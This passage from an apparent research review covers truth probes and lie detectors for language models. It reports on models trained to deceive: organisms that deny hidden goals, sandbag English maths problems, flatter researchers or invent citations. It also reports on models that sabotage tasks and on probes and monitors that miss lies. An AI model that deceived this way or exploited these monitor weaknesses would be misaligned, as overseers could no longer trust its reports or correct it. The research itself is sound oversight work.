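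This test uses the models' output probabilities, so it does not show that the truth direction changed. But it does suggest that developers should check for damage using unfamiliar subjects, because the models' judgements of familiar ones, such as Baghdad or the Great Wall of China, held up. Standard tests would also miss the damage, at least in the models trained to believe facts in the prompt. Those models lost some separation but scored about as well as the original on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic.

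### False claims mixed into ordinary training

A developer can also train a model on falsehoods by accident, when updating it on fresh web text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) simulated this with continued pre-training, which resumes next-token training on new documents. They wrote texts in several styles that misstated well-known facts, for example by saying that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They then trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of accurate and false text.

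When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most models did so more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or more, the rate was between 79% and 91%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the 3B model. For the targeted facts, this looks more like the planted answer replacing the true one than a general blurring of true and false.

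However, the amount of false data needed to change the model's answer depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the hockey example, a fill-in-the-blank prompt produced the wrong answer with only 10% false data, while a direct question did so only at 100%. Between those levels, the model has no settled belief about what hockey players hit, since its answer changes with the wording.

Churina and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the wrong answer replaced the right one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation to see which word it favours. On a question about a horse-like animal with stripes, the healthy and altered models both favoured "zebra" until layer 9, where the altered one switched to "okapi". On a question about the fastest animal, the altered model shifted towards "tiger" only from about layer 26. If truth scores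 behave similarly, a probe at a middle layer could miss a change that happens later.

These are only two examples, and the early part of the second is hard to interpret. The lens already favoured "cheetah" at the embedding layer, where the vector represents only the last token of the prompt because attention has not yet moved information between tokens. That early preference therefore cannot reflect a belief about the fastest animal. The experiment also measured only which words the model favoured for the planted facts, so it does not show what happened to the truth direction or to other facts.

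### Which other facts move

A developer should want some spill-over. A model that really believes cakes bake at 450°F should also revise its estimate of a bakery's energy bill. The Llama experiment measured spill-over by scoring 20 statements that each false fact would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements.

After training on false mathematics, the 8B model's score for the false fact rose by 0.54. Scores for related statements rose by 0.16, and scores for their negations fell by 0.26. After the cake training, the score for the false instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but scores for related statements hardly changed. The general gap narrowed by only 0.10, so a loss of separability cannot explain most of that 0.38 rise. In the 3B model, scores for related statements about cakes rose by 0.27, but training on false facts also changed the scores of unrelated statements,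 which should have stayed the same.

Other spill-over has no logical connection to the new fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on single strange texts, one of which said that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They call this priming, and measure it as

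priming = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

over prompts on the same theme, such as colours. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would count as a hundredfold increase even though the word remained an unlikely answer, so a high score does not mean that the model believes sand is vermilion. But a truth probe that partly tracks how probable a sentence is could still give "the sand is vermilion" a higher score.

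Across 1,320 texts, the best predictor of priming was how improbable the keyword was in its text before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. This relationship appeared after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. To test whether the keyword's improbability causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that produced the most priming, adding intermediate sentences that made the keyword more probable. The typical priming score fell by 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50% in a Gemma and a Llama model, while the models still learned the text. A developer might therefore reduce unintended effects by introducing an implausible claim gradually. Whether this would also protect the truth direction is untested.

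The structure of a model's existing knowledge affects where new facts spread. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced each answer in known relations, such as which continent a place is in, with an arbitrary word. If "crab" replaces Europe, a model that learns "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, without being told the rule. They tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

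The new answers spread better when a linear probe could more accurately read the original relation from the model's activations before training. Within each model, this correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it remained at 0.70 or above after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the relation, how many subjects and answers the relation had, and how common the subjects were in training text. Recall was a weaker predictor. The mistakes also fit the pattern, as 21.5% of the wrong answers matched one of the probe's top three guesses for that subject, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

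For the cake example, this suggests that the model would more readily apply 450°F to muffins if, before training, a probe could read from its activations that cakes and muffins bake at similar temperatures. This is an extrapolation, because Mehri and Schütze presented their new facts as details from a novel and did not measure truth scores. But a developer can use it to guess before training, with little effort, which neighbouring facts to check afterwards.

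### When to freeze a probe and when to refit it

Refitting a probe allows for rotation, but Jayabahu found a case where it produced an apparent change when there was none. He gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 15 different system prompts in the game with allies and rivals, without altering its weights. A probe fitted on ally trials under one prompt and then frozen had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 for the true bit on rival trials under the other 14. When he refitted the probe on ally trials under each prompt, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

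Under one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. Both probes used the same activations from the same trials, so the difference came entirely from the probes. An overseer with only the refitted score might have concluded that the prompt had reversed or hidden the model's representation of the truth. The model's behaviour would not have exposed the mistake, because the model lied on about 80% of rival trials both under that prompt and under another where the refitted probe scored 0.998.

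Freezing the probes can also fail. Jayabahu took probes trained to read a bit stated in the prompt and applied them to a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. He scored the two on different trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie-detecting probe to choose which answers a careful labeller should review, trained Llama models on the resulting preferences, and measured how often the trained models lied undetected. Refitting the probe on the trained models' activations changed this rate by no more than it varied between runs, for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

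This is weaker support for frozen probes than it sounds, because Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the trained models' answers through the original model and applied the original probe to that model's activations, not to the trained models' own. They also kept the trained models' output probabilities close to those of a reference model, which probably limited how much the activations could change. Both probes were trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, whereas Jayabahu's refitted probes were trained only on allies.

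Scoring the altered model's answers with the original model would also not help with an implanted belief. The original model would represent "cakes bake at 450°F" as false whether or not the altered model had come to believe it. The score could show that an answer conflicts with the old belief, but not whether the altered model still holds that belief.

A frozen probe is the right choice for comparing prompts on a model with unchanged weights, as long as it still works on known cases under each prompt. It is also a good first choice after fine-tuning if it still ranks unrelated facts correctly on the altered model. Because the probe is the same, any change in the scores for 350°F and 450°F must come from the activations.

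Researchers should refit the probe when the frozen one has become unreliable on unrelated facts and a new one again ranks true statements above false ones. The new training set should leave out anything close to the implanted fact. If the 450°F claim has spread to muffins, the model may now represent as true a muffin statement that the researcher labels false. Where possible, the set should also include cases in which the true answer and the prescribed answer differ, or the refitted probe may learn to track the prescribed answer. If even a refitted probe cannot rank unrelated facts correctly, its scores for the baking claims are not worth interpreting.

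Refitting matters most when developers use the probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes updated or retrained as the model changes. A frozen probe's score for an undesired behaviour can fall while the behaviour continues.

In other cases, Jayabahu recommends reporting a frozen probe's scores beside the refitted ones before treating a difference between them as a change in the model. If both probes rank unrelated facts correctly but give conflicting scores for 350°F and 450°F, the researcher can't tell from either score what the model believes and has to look again at how the model sets the oven.

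## Lie detectors tested on models trained to lie

An overseer who suspects that a fine-tuned model is lying about baking temperatures could run a lie detector on its answers. How much the overseer can trust the result depends on how well the detector detects lies that a model learned in training. This is hard to measure because the researcher first needs a model that is definitely lying.

### Lie, belief or reflex

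A model trained to say the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be answering by reflex. Its output looks the same in all three cases, but a perfect lie detector would flag only the lie.

Wrong labels distort a detector's score. Suppose a test set has 100 statements labelled as lies, but the model believed or was only reciting 40 of them. A perfect detector would flag the other 60 and pass every honest answer, so its measured balanced accuracy would be (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. A detector that can't recognise a lie but flags anything strange might flag all 100 and score higher.

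Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the reflex problem by comparing two animals with a poker player. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will believe. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is more like the dog. Testing this requires further experiments, such as checking whether the model's behaviour changes when its target becomes suspicious.

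Prompting a model to lie doesn't avoid the problem, because the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the plain statement changed its belief about itself. More theatrical prompts, such as one about a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, had a weaker effect, and Gemini almost always gave its real identity when asked to stop role-playing.

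A false answer may also be an attempt to follow instructions. In one test, a user says that a correct answer to a question about viruses will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so the wrong answer was hardly an attempt to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many of these organisms are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable about itself even before fine-tuning, so what they say about themselves is poor evidence of what they believe. Without fine-tuning, Llama falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. It also said it had habits it had never learned,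 such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

### The Apollo probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research built one of the best-known lie detectors, a linear probe often called the Apollo probe. They paired factual sentences with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and left out the end of each sentence so that the model might still have been about to say something false. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions.

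Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies, with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could match the published performance only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the method described in the paper. The described method averages the scores within each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pooled token scores from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. With the described method, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on a role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

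The code's threshold could be too low if short replies tend to score high. Suppose 970 ordinary replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each and 30 short ones have 5 high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens are less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens, but that threshold would flag all 30 short replies, which are 3% of the replies. Correcting the threshold does not change the probe's AUROC.

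### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built new model organisms whose beliefs they could check. They used Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they reply. For each organism, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour and telling the model to deny it when asked. They collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt and had GPT-5.5 make small edits for consistency. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions and edited answers, without the prompt.

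There were seven hidden behaviours:

- avoiding help that could increase animal suffering
- giving only praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers
- inventing citations on AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
- deliberately getting maths questions wrong when they are in English

Two base models would give 14 organisms, but one did not lie consistently enough to use.

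One model organism, for example, assumes the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then replies that it has no such information.

The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. But they had also trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so a model might have been repeating it. They gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, such as a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. Gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. By comparison, an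 earlier organism meant to assume its users were female assumed they were male 23% of the time.

These checks resemble Slocum and colleagues' tests of whether a model uses an implanted fact in unfamiliar tasks. They are good evidence for the gender and maths organisms, but the evidence for the other four behaviours comes mainly from the reasoning.

The approach is also partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to find a case where it reveals that belief. The test can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes, which rules out any model that hides its belief everywhere.

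### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including the Apollo probe and a new one called Did-You-Lie. To train Did-You-Lie, they told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a famous city is in. They then asked whether it had lied and trained the probe on the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer. The answer is no both when the model was honest and when it denies a lie, so the probe can't rely on the word alone.

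Another detector gives the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and uses the model's probabilities for yes and no to predict whether it lied. The fourth detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the tested model's reasoning but not that model's system prompt.

The test of prompted lies used about 5,000 examples based on trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It included 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

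On the trained organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. Cooney and colleagues trained each detector separately on every model, so a truth direction that had only rotated during fine-tuning can't explain the drop. A badly placed threshold explains some of the drop for the two probes, which still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often.

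To find out whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie was responsible, they gave the unaltered Qwen 3.5 27B the gender organisms' system prompts, which made it tell the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions method had 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy.

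This control covers only the gender lies, though, and Did-You-Lie seems to have performed best on those. In *Telling FIBS*, a later study of the same organisms, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) estimated from a published chart that Did-You-Lie's AUROC was about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms. It was 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted versions, so fine-tuning lowered it by perhaps 0.1. On the other organisms its AUROC was about 0.74, but without a prompted version of those lies we can't tell how much fine-tuning contributed to the lower score.

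The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, the best of the four detectors. The test favoured it because the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

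### What detectors learn besides lying

An earlier benchmark, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), covers prompted and trained lies by open-weight models. Both the Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method had close to chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. But some of its labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues checked Llama's answers in the setting that pressures models with harmful questions, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones, so even a good detector would have scored poorly there.

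Detectors can also score too well if the conversation reveals the label. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, some answering as an ordinary assistant and some as characters such as a conspiracy theorist. In the simplest comparison, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt and every false one follows a character's. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.901 and an Apollo-style probe had 0.862. When they placed both answers after the character's prompt, the scores fell to 0.328 and 0.438.

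The probes had apparently relied on the prompt for much of their success. This is plausible for the Apollo probe, since its training examples differ mainly in whether the instruction asks for honesty. However, von Klinski and colleagues count any contradiction of the assistant's usual belief as a lie, even if the model has temporarily adopted the character's view. A probe that followed the character's belief would therefore score badly even if it correctly tracked what the model believed at the time.

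In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to recognise their own lies. They put models under pressure in 12 settings, such as representing a family accused of crimes or playing chess when a strong result would get the model deleted. They looked for answers that contradicted what the model said under neutral questioning. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

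They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the model without the fine-tuning. Detectors trained on false denials of one ability worked well on deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves a claim of inability, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors seemed to rely on features of a particular setting.

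Some of the examples may not have been lies. In one setting, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model picks it and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the real reason for the choice. In that case, there is no hidden belief for training to bring out, and a detector could only learn that starred answers tend to come with bad explanations.

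In a July 2026 contest, nineteen teams tried to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models, including fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles. One version of Gemma, for example, said that Somalia is a delicious pasta. EleutherAI, one of the teams, reports that the contest's baseline version of Did-You-Lie had a mean AUROC of only 0.565 across the three model families and two datasets, and that EleutherAI's own method reached 0.945.

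Most of that performance came from checking facts. A separate model with 9 billion parameters worked out its own answer to the question, rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of claims, and judged whether the reply was deceptive. This method reached 0.926 without access to the suspect's activations or output probabilities. It would flag "cakes bake at 450°F" whether the suspect was lying or had come to believe it. EleutherAI itself questions how far this counts as lie detection. The five linear probes it tested were unreliable, and each ranked lies and honest answers significantly backwards on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

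### Censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied false answers that come from ordinary commercial training. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes told the truth, so they had retained at least some of the suppressed knowledge. After training on honest answers to unrelated questions, the smaller model revealed 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts, up from 26%.

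The best detection method was self-classification, which involved showing a model its own reply as if another model had written it and asking whether the reply was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Linear probes, trained on identical statements paired with instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, nearly matched self-classification on the smaller model but did worse on the larger one.

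These results are more encouraging for probes than those from models trained to lie. However, Casademunt and colleagues labelled replies by factual accuracy without establishing what the model believed about each one. They also chose the probes' instructions and layers based partly on the probes' performance on ten similar questions. The results show that the models retain information about which claims are false, but not that every false reply is a lie.

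### Better results from a larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues got the strongest results for probes, using seven of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built. Their training data, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. In half of them, the final reply contains a falsehood that a reader could identify from the conversation or common knowledge, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned.

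About three quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No" added at the end. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a dishonest one. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting which word was used or whether the earlier answer was honest.

They asked each organism about the goal it had and about goals it lacked. It denied both, so some denials were lies and others were honest. They removed the written reasoning, added "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the conversation twice, once with each answer:

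contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

If the denial was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is honest, so the contrast should be high. After a lie, a probe might score "Yes" at 0.8 and "No" at 0.3, for a contrast of 0.5. After an honest denial, it might score them at 0.4 and 0.6, for a contrast of −0.2. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out, as in the calculation of surviving belief.

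The table gives the results for their most elaborate probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. The last column uses a threshold that would flag at most 2% of each organism's honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praising Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
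| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Failing at English maths | 0.63 | 5% |
| Assuming a female user | 0.81 | 48% |
| Assuming a male user | 0.83 | 25% |
| Recommending Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |

The probe adds little information beyond the model's own output probabilities. After the same question, the gap between the model's probabilities for "No" and "Yes" had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. Although the organisms deny their goals, their output probabilities still partly indicate that they are lying.

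The same probes did well on the censorship questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. But this test compared only the most deceptive answers with fully truthful ones and left out 81% to 92% of each model's replies. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so differences in subject may have made the two groups easier to separate.

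Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the probes to detect sabotage by AI agents. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Since those actions contain the evidence of sabotage, this result doesn't show that the probes can find a hidden belief.

### The persona without a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. When asked about renting graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and never to free-tier users. In both tiers it denied having a hidden goal.

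In the enterprise tier, the probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly and caught 94% of the lies. In the free tier, its AUROC for the same kind of denial fell to 0.75, and it flagged only 2%. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. Its denial is arguably true, since the model behaves normally in that tier.

This comparison also gives evidence against another explanation for the good results, that the probe mistakes a familiar subject for a lie. This could happen because fine-tuning leaves traces and each organism has trained heavily on its own goal. But the same weights produced both sets of Bird Labs denials, and the system prompts differed only in the line naming the tier, so a probe that responded only to the subject should have flagged the free-tier denials too. The remaining AUROC of 0.75 could still come partly from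 such a trace.

The maths organism may also have a belief that depends on context. It showed its hidden behaviour on 94% of Cooney and colleagues' new maths problems, yet the probe barely detected its lies when someone simply asked about the goal (AUROC 0.63). The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation first included one of the model's deliberately wrong answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until something reminds it.

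A simpler possibility is that the extra turn just made the lies easier for the probe to detect. It puts an example of the bad behaviour into the conversation before each lie but not before the honest denials, and the probe was trained on lies that the conversation exposes. AUROC rose for all eight organisms, including those whose beliefs were not in doubt.

### Why the results differ

The good and bad results look much closer when compared at similar thresholds. In *Telling FIBS*, the median share of lies caught was 40% at a false positive rate of at most 2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of roughly (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, compared with 0.65 for Did-You-Lie in the earlier study. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set their threshold using each organism's own honest denials, which a real overseer may not have, whereas Cooney and colleagues used ordinary chat replies.

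The newer probes do rank lies better. In a closer comparison with Did-You-Lie on the seven shared behaviours, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the new probe and 0.75 for the old one. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in the conversation for this comparison, so the new probe could have read the model's own statement of its hidden goal. That can't fully explain the result, because the median for the same seven organisms was still 0.90 when the reasoning was removed.

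The new probe's complexity isn't the whole explanation either. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on FIBS, the median AUROC was 0.86 at the best of the deeper layers and 0.74 at the worst. When they added the question about truthfulness, all four of their probe designs had medians between 0.89 and 0.91. The training data and the added question therefore probably matter at least as much as the probe's design. The two studies also compared lies with different sets of honest answers, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

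A larger training set may help more than a more varied one. In the sabotage tests, the probes kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples, but covering more kinds of conversation made little difference once the training set was large. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that combining different kinds of lie did not help their detectors generalise. They trained on about 5,000 examples at a time, which might have been too few, and they fine-tuned low-rank adapters instead of fitting probes, so the two results are not directly comparable.

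It is also unclear how well either set of results applies to a model that recites one false fact. The organisms mostly lie about their own behaviour, and the truth appears in their reasoning shortly before the denial. A model that answers "450°F" may show no sign of still representing 350°F. The contest included models that stated plain factual falsehoods, and the baseline probes mostly did poorly on them. Probes did better on the censored models, which also state falsehoods learned in training, but those models sometimes reveal their knowledge by answering correctly. If a model never answers 350°F again, an unflagged answer could mean that it now believes 450°F or that the detector missed a lie.

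## Probe failures that would mislead an overseer

An overseer may reach the wrong conclusion about a model because the probe is faulty or because the overseer misinterpreted its score. A probe is faulty if its score does not track the property it should measure, which here is usually belief. An overseer misinterprets a score when the score tracks something real but does not support the conclusion. A better probe would not prevent misinterpretation, so it helps to know which kind of error has occurred.

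### Six wrong conclusions

The simplest mistake is to assume that an honest answer is true. A model that has come to believe that Roman concrete absorbs methane is not lying when it tells an engineer so, and a perfect lie detector would classify the answer as honest. That result would be correct, but an overseer who used the detector to check facts would misinterpret it.

A lie can also pass a truth probe because training changed the probe's score. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on absurd answers. The models still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but the probe had trouble telling true answers from absurd ones. If the multiple-choice results are the better guide to what the models believed, the probe was wrong.

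A probe's scores can be reversed even when the model's activations still encode the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards, yet another probe recovered the true bit from the same activations. An overseer who saw only the reversed scores might take them as proof that the model had lost the truth or was hiding it. Concluding that the truth was lost would mistake the probe's error for a change in what the model encodes.

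A developer may declare an edit successful because the probe's scores for the old and new claims have swapped. Slocum and colleagues saw such swaps in models that had only been given a persuasive prompt, and those models often abandoned the new claim when challenged. The probe may have correctly read what the model treated as true at that moment, but it would be a mistake to infer a lasting belief from that reading.

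A probe can also make the opposite mistake and flag a claim as a lie when the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes picked out subtle false facts of a kind that edited models defended and used in new tasks. Such a probe would be wrong as a lie detector because its training labels were based on what is true rather than what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could itself notice the difference between implanted and true facts, and infer that an implanted fact might be false.

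Finally, fine-tuning can bring the scores of true and false statements closer together on every subject, and an overseer may take this as a sign of dishonesty. In the Llama experiment described in the online post *what happens when you train models on false facts*, training on genuine mathematics narrowed the gap nearly as much as training on false facts did. The scores did change, but an overseer would be wrong to attribute the change to dishonesty.

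### Which failures do the most harm

The table ranks these failures for three uses of a probe, with 1 as the most harmful. The ranking is a judgement, and failures with neighbouring ranks often differ little in harm.

| Wrong conclusion | Kind of error | Monitoring answers | Verifying a belief edit | Arguing that a model has no dangerous goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest answer must be true | Interpretation | 2 | 6 | 2 |
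| A lie is honest, because training moved the score | Probe | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A reversed score proves the model lost or hid the truth | Both | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A swapped score proves the edit worked | Interpretation | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A believed falsehood is a lie | Probe | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A general drop in separability shows dishonesty | Interpretation | 3 | 5 | 6 |

For monitoring, a missed lie is worse than a missed sincere mistake. Both can harm the user, but a fact-checker can catch a wrong baking temperature and may have no way to check a lie about the model's own aims. Flagging a falsehood the model believes does little harm and may help, because the reviewer can correct the answer. A general drop in separability could do more damage if the overseer starts to distrust everything the model says, or if the extra false alarms lead reviewers to ignore the monitor.

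Monitoring for lies also misses many answers that mislead without stating anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, prepared three answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A truth probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 84% of the false answers, 54% of the misleading ones, and 23% of the honest ones.

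That probe had learned from isolated statements. When Berger trained and tested it on short dialogues instead, it flagged 74% of the misleading answers and only 7% of the honest ones. This may be partly because a dialogue shows when an answer does not address the question, a weaker clue than an intent to deceive.

When a developer verifies an edit, such as one meant to overwrite a dangerous recipe, the worst mistake is to believe that the old knowledge is gone when it remains. Either a swapped or a reversed score could cause this mistake. If the model believes the new falsehood and the probe scores it as honest, there is no harm, because the developer wanted the model to believe it. If the probe flags such a falsehood, the developer may discard a good edit or train the model further. That mostly wastes effort, although the extra training could damage other knowledge.

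Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend testing updates for belief as well as recall, because surviving belief was associated with misalignment. This advice is useful only to the extent that the test measures belief accurately.

When a probe is used to argue that a model has no dangerous goal, false reassurance is worse than a false alarm because it may end an investigation that a false alarm would extend. The next most serious failure after a missed lie is a sincere denial of a goal the model does have. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a misaligned goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. In a related case, the Bird Labs model organism's free-tier denials mostly passed the probe, but the same weights promoted the company to enterprise customers.

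A swapped score ranks third because it could wrongly persuade safety testers that a model believes nobody is testing it.

### Ten thousand answers

A monitor's detection rate matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and the monitor flags 1% of the 9,900 honest ones. It raises 99 false alarms, however many lies it catches.

The Apollo probe caught 73.2% of lies on a role-playing dataset after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. On models trained to lie, its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. With a 1% false positive rate, that implies a detection rate d of 5%:

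(d + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, so d = 0.05

| | 73.2% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 73 | 5 |
| Lies missed | 27 | 95 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Share of flagged answers that are lies | 42% | 5% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are lies | 0.27% | 0.96% |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody measured the 5% directly, and the false positive rate on the trained models may have differed from 1% because Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary chat replies.

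With 73.2% detection, reviewers would read 172 flagged answers and find that more than two in five were lies, so the probe could be a useful monitor. With 5% detection, they would read 104 flagged answers to find five lies. An overseer would also learn almost nothing from the lack of a flag, because 0.96% of unflagged answers would be lies, compared with 1% of all answers.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably solve this. If a model lies in reply to 50 questions and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each lie, the monitor has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of catching at least one. But it will also flag an honest model at least once in about 40% of such sessions. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because if training has moved the score for a particular lie, the probe may miss that lie however often the overseer asks about it.

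### Checks that expose the failures

No single check can show that a probe tracks belief, but each of the following can rule out a particular alternative.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the reference fact and the implanted fact together | A drift that raises or lowers both scores equally | Whether the probe follows belief or the trained assertion |
| Implant true facts as well as false ones | A probe that treats anything recently trained as false | Other differences between the true and false documents |
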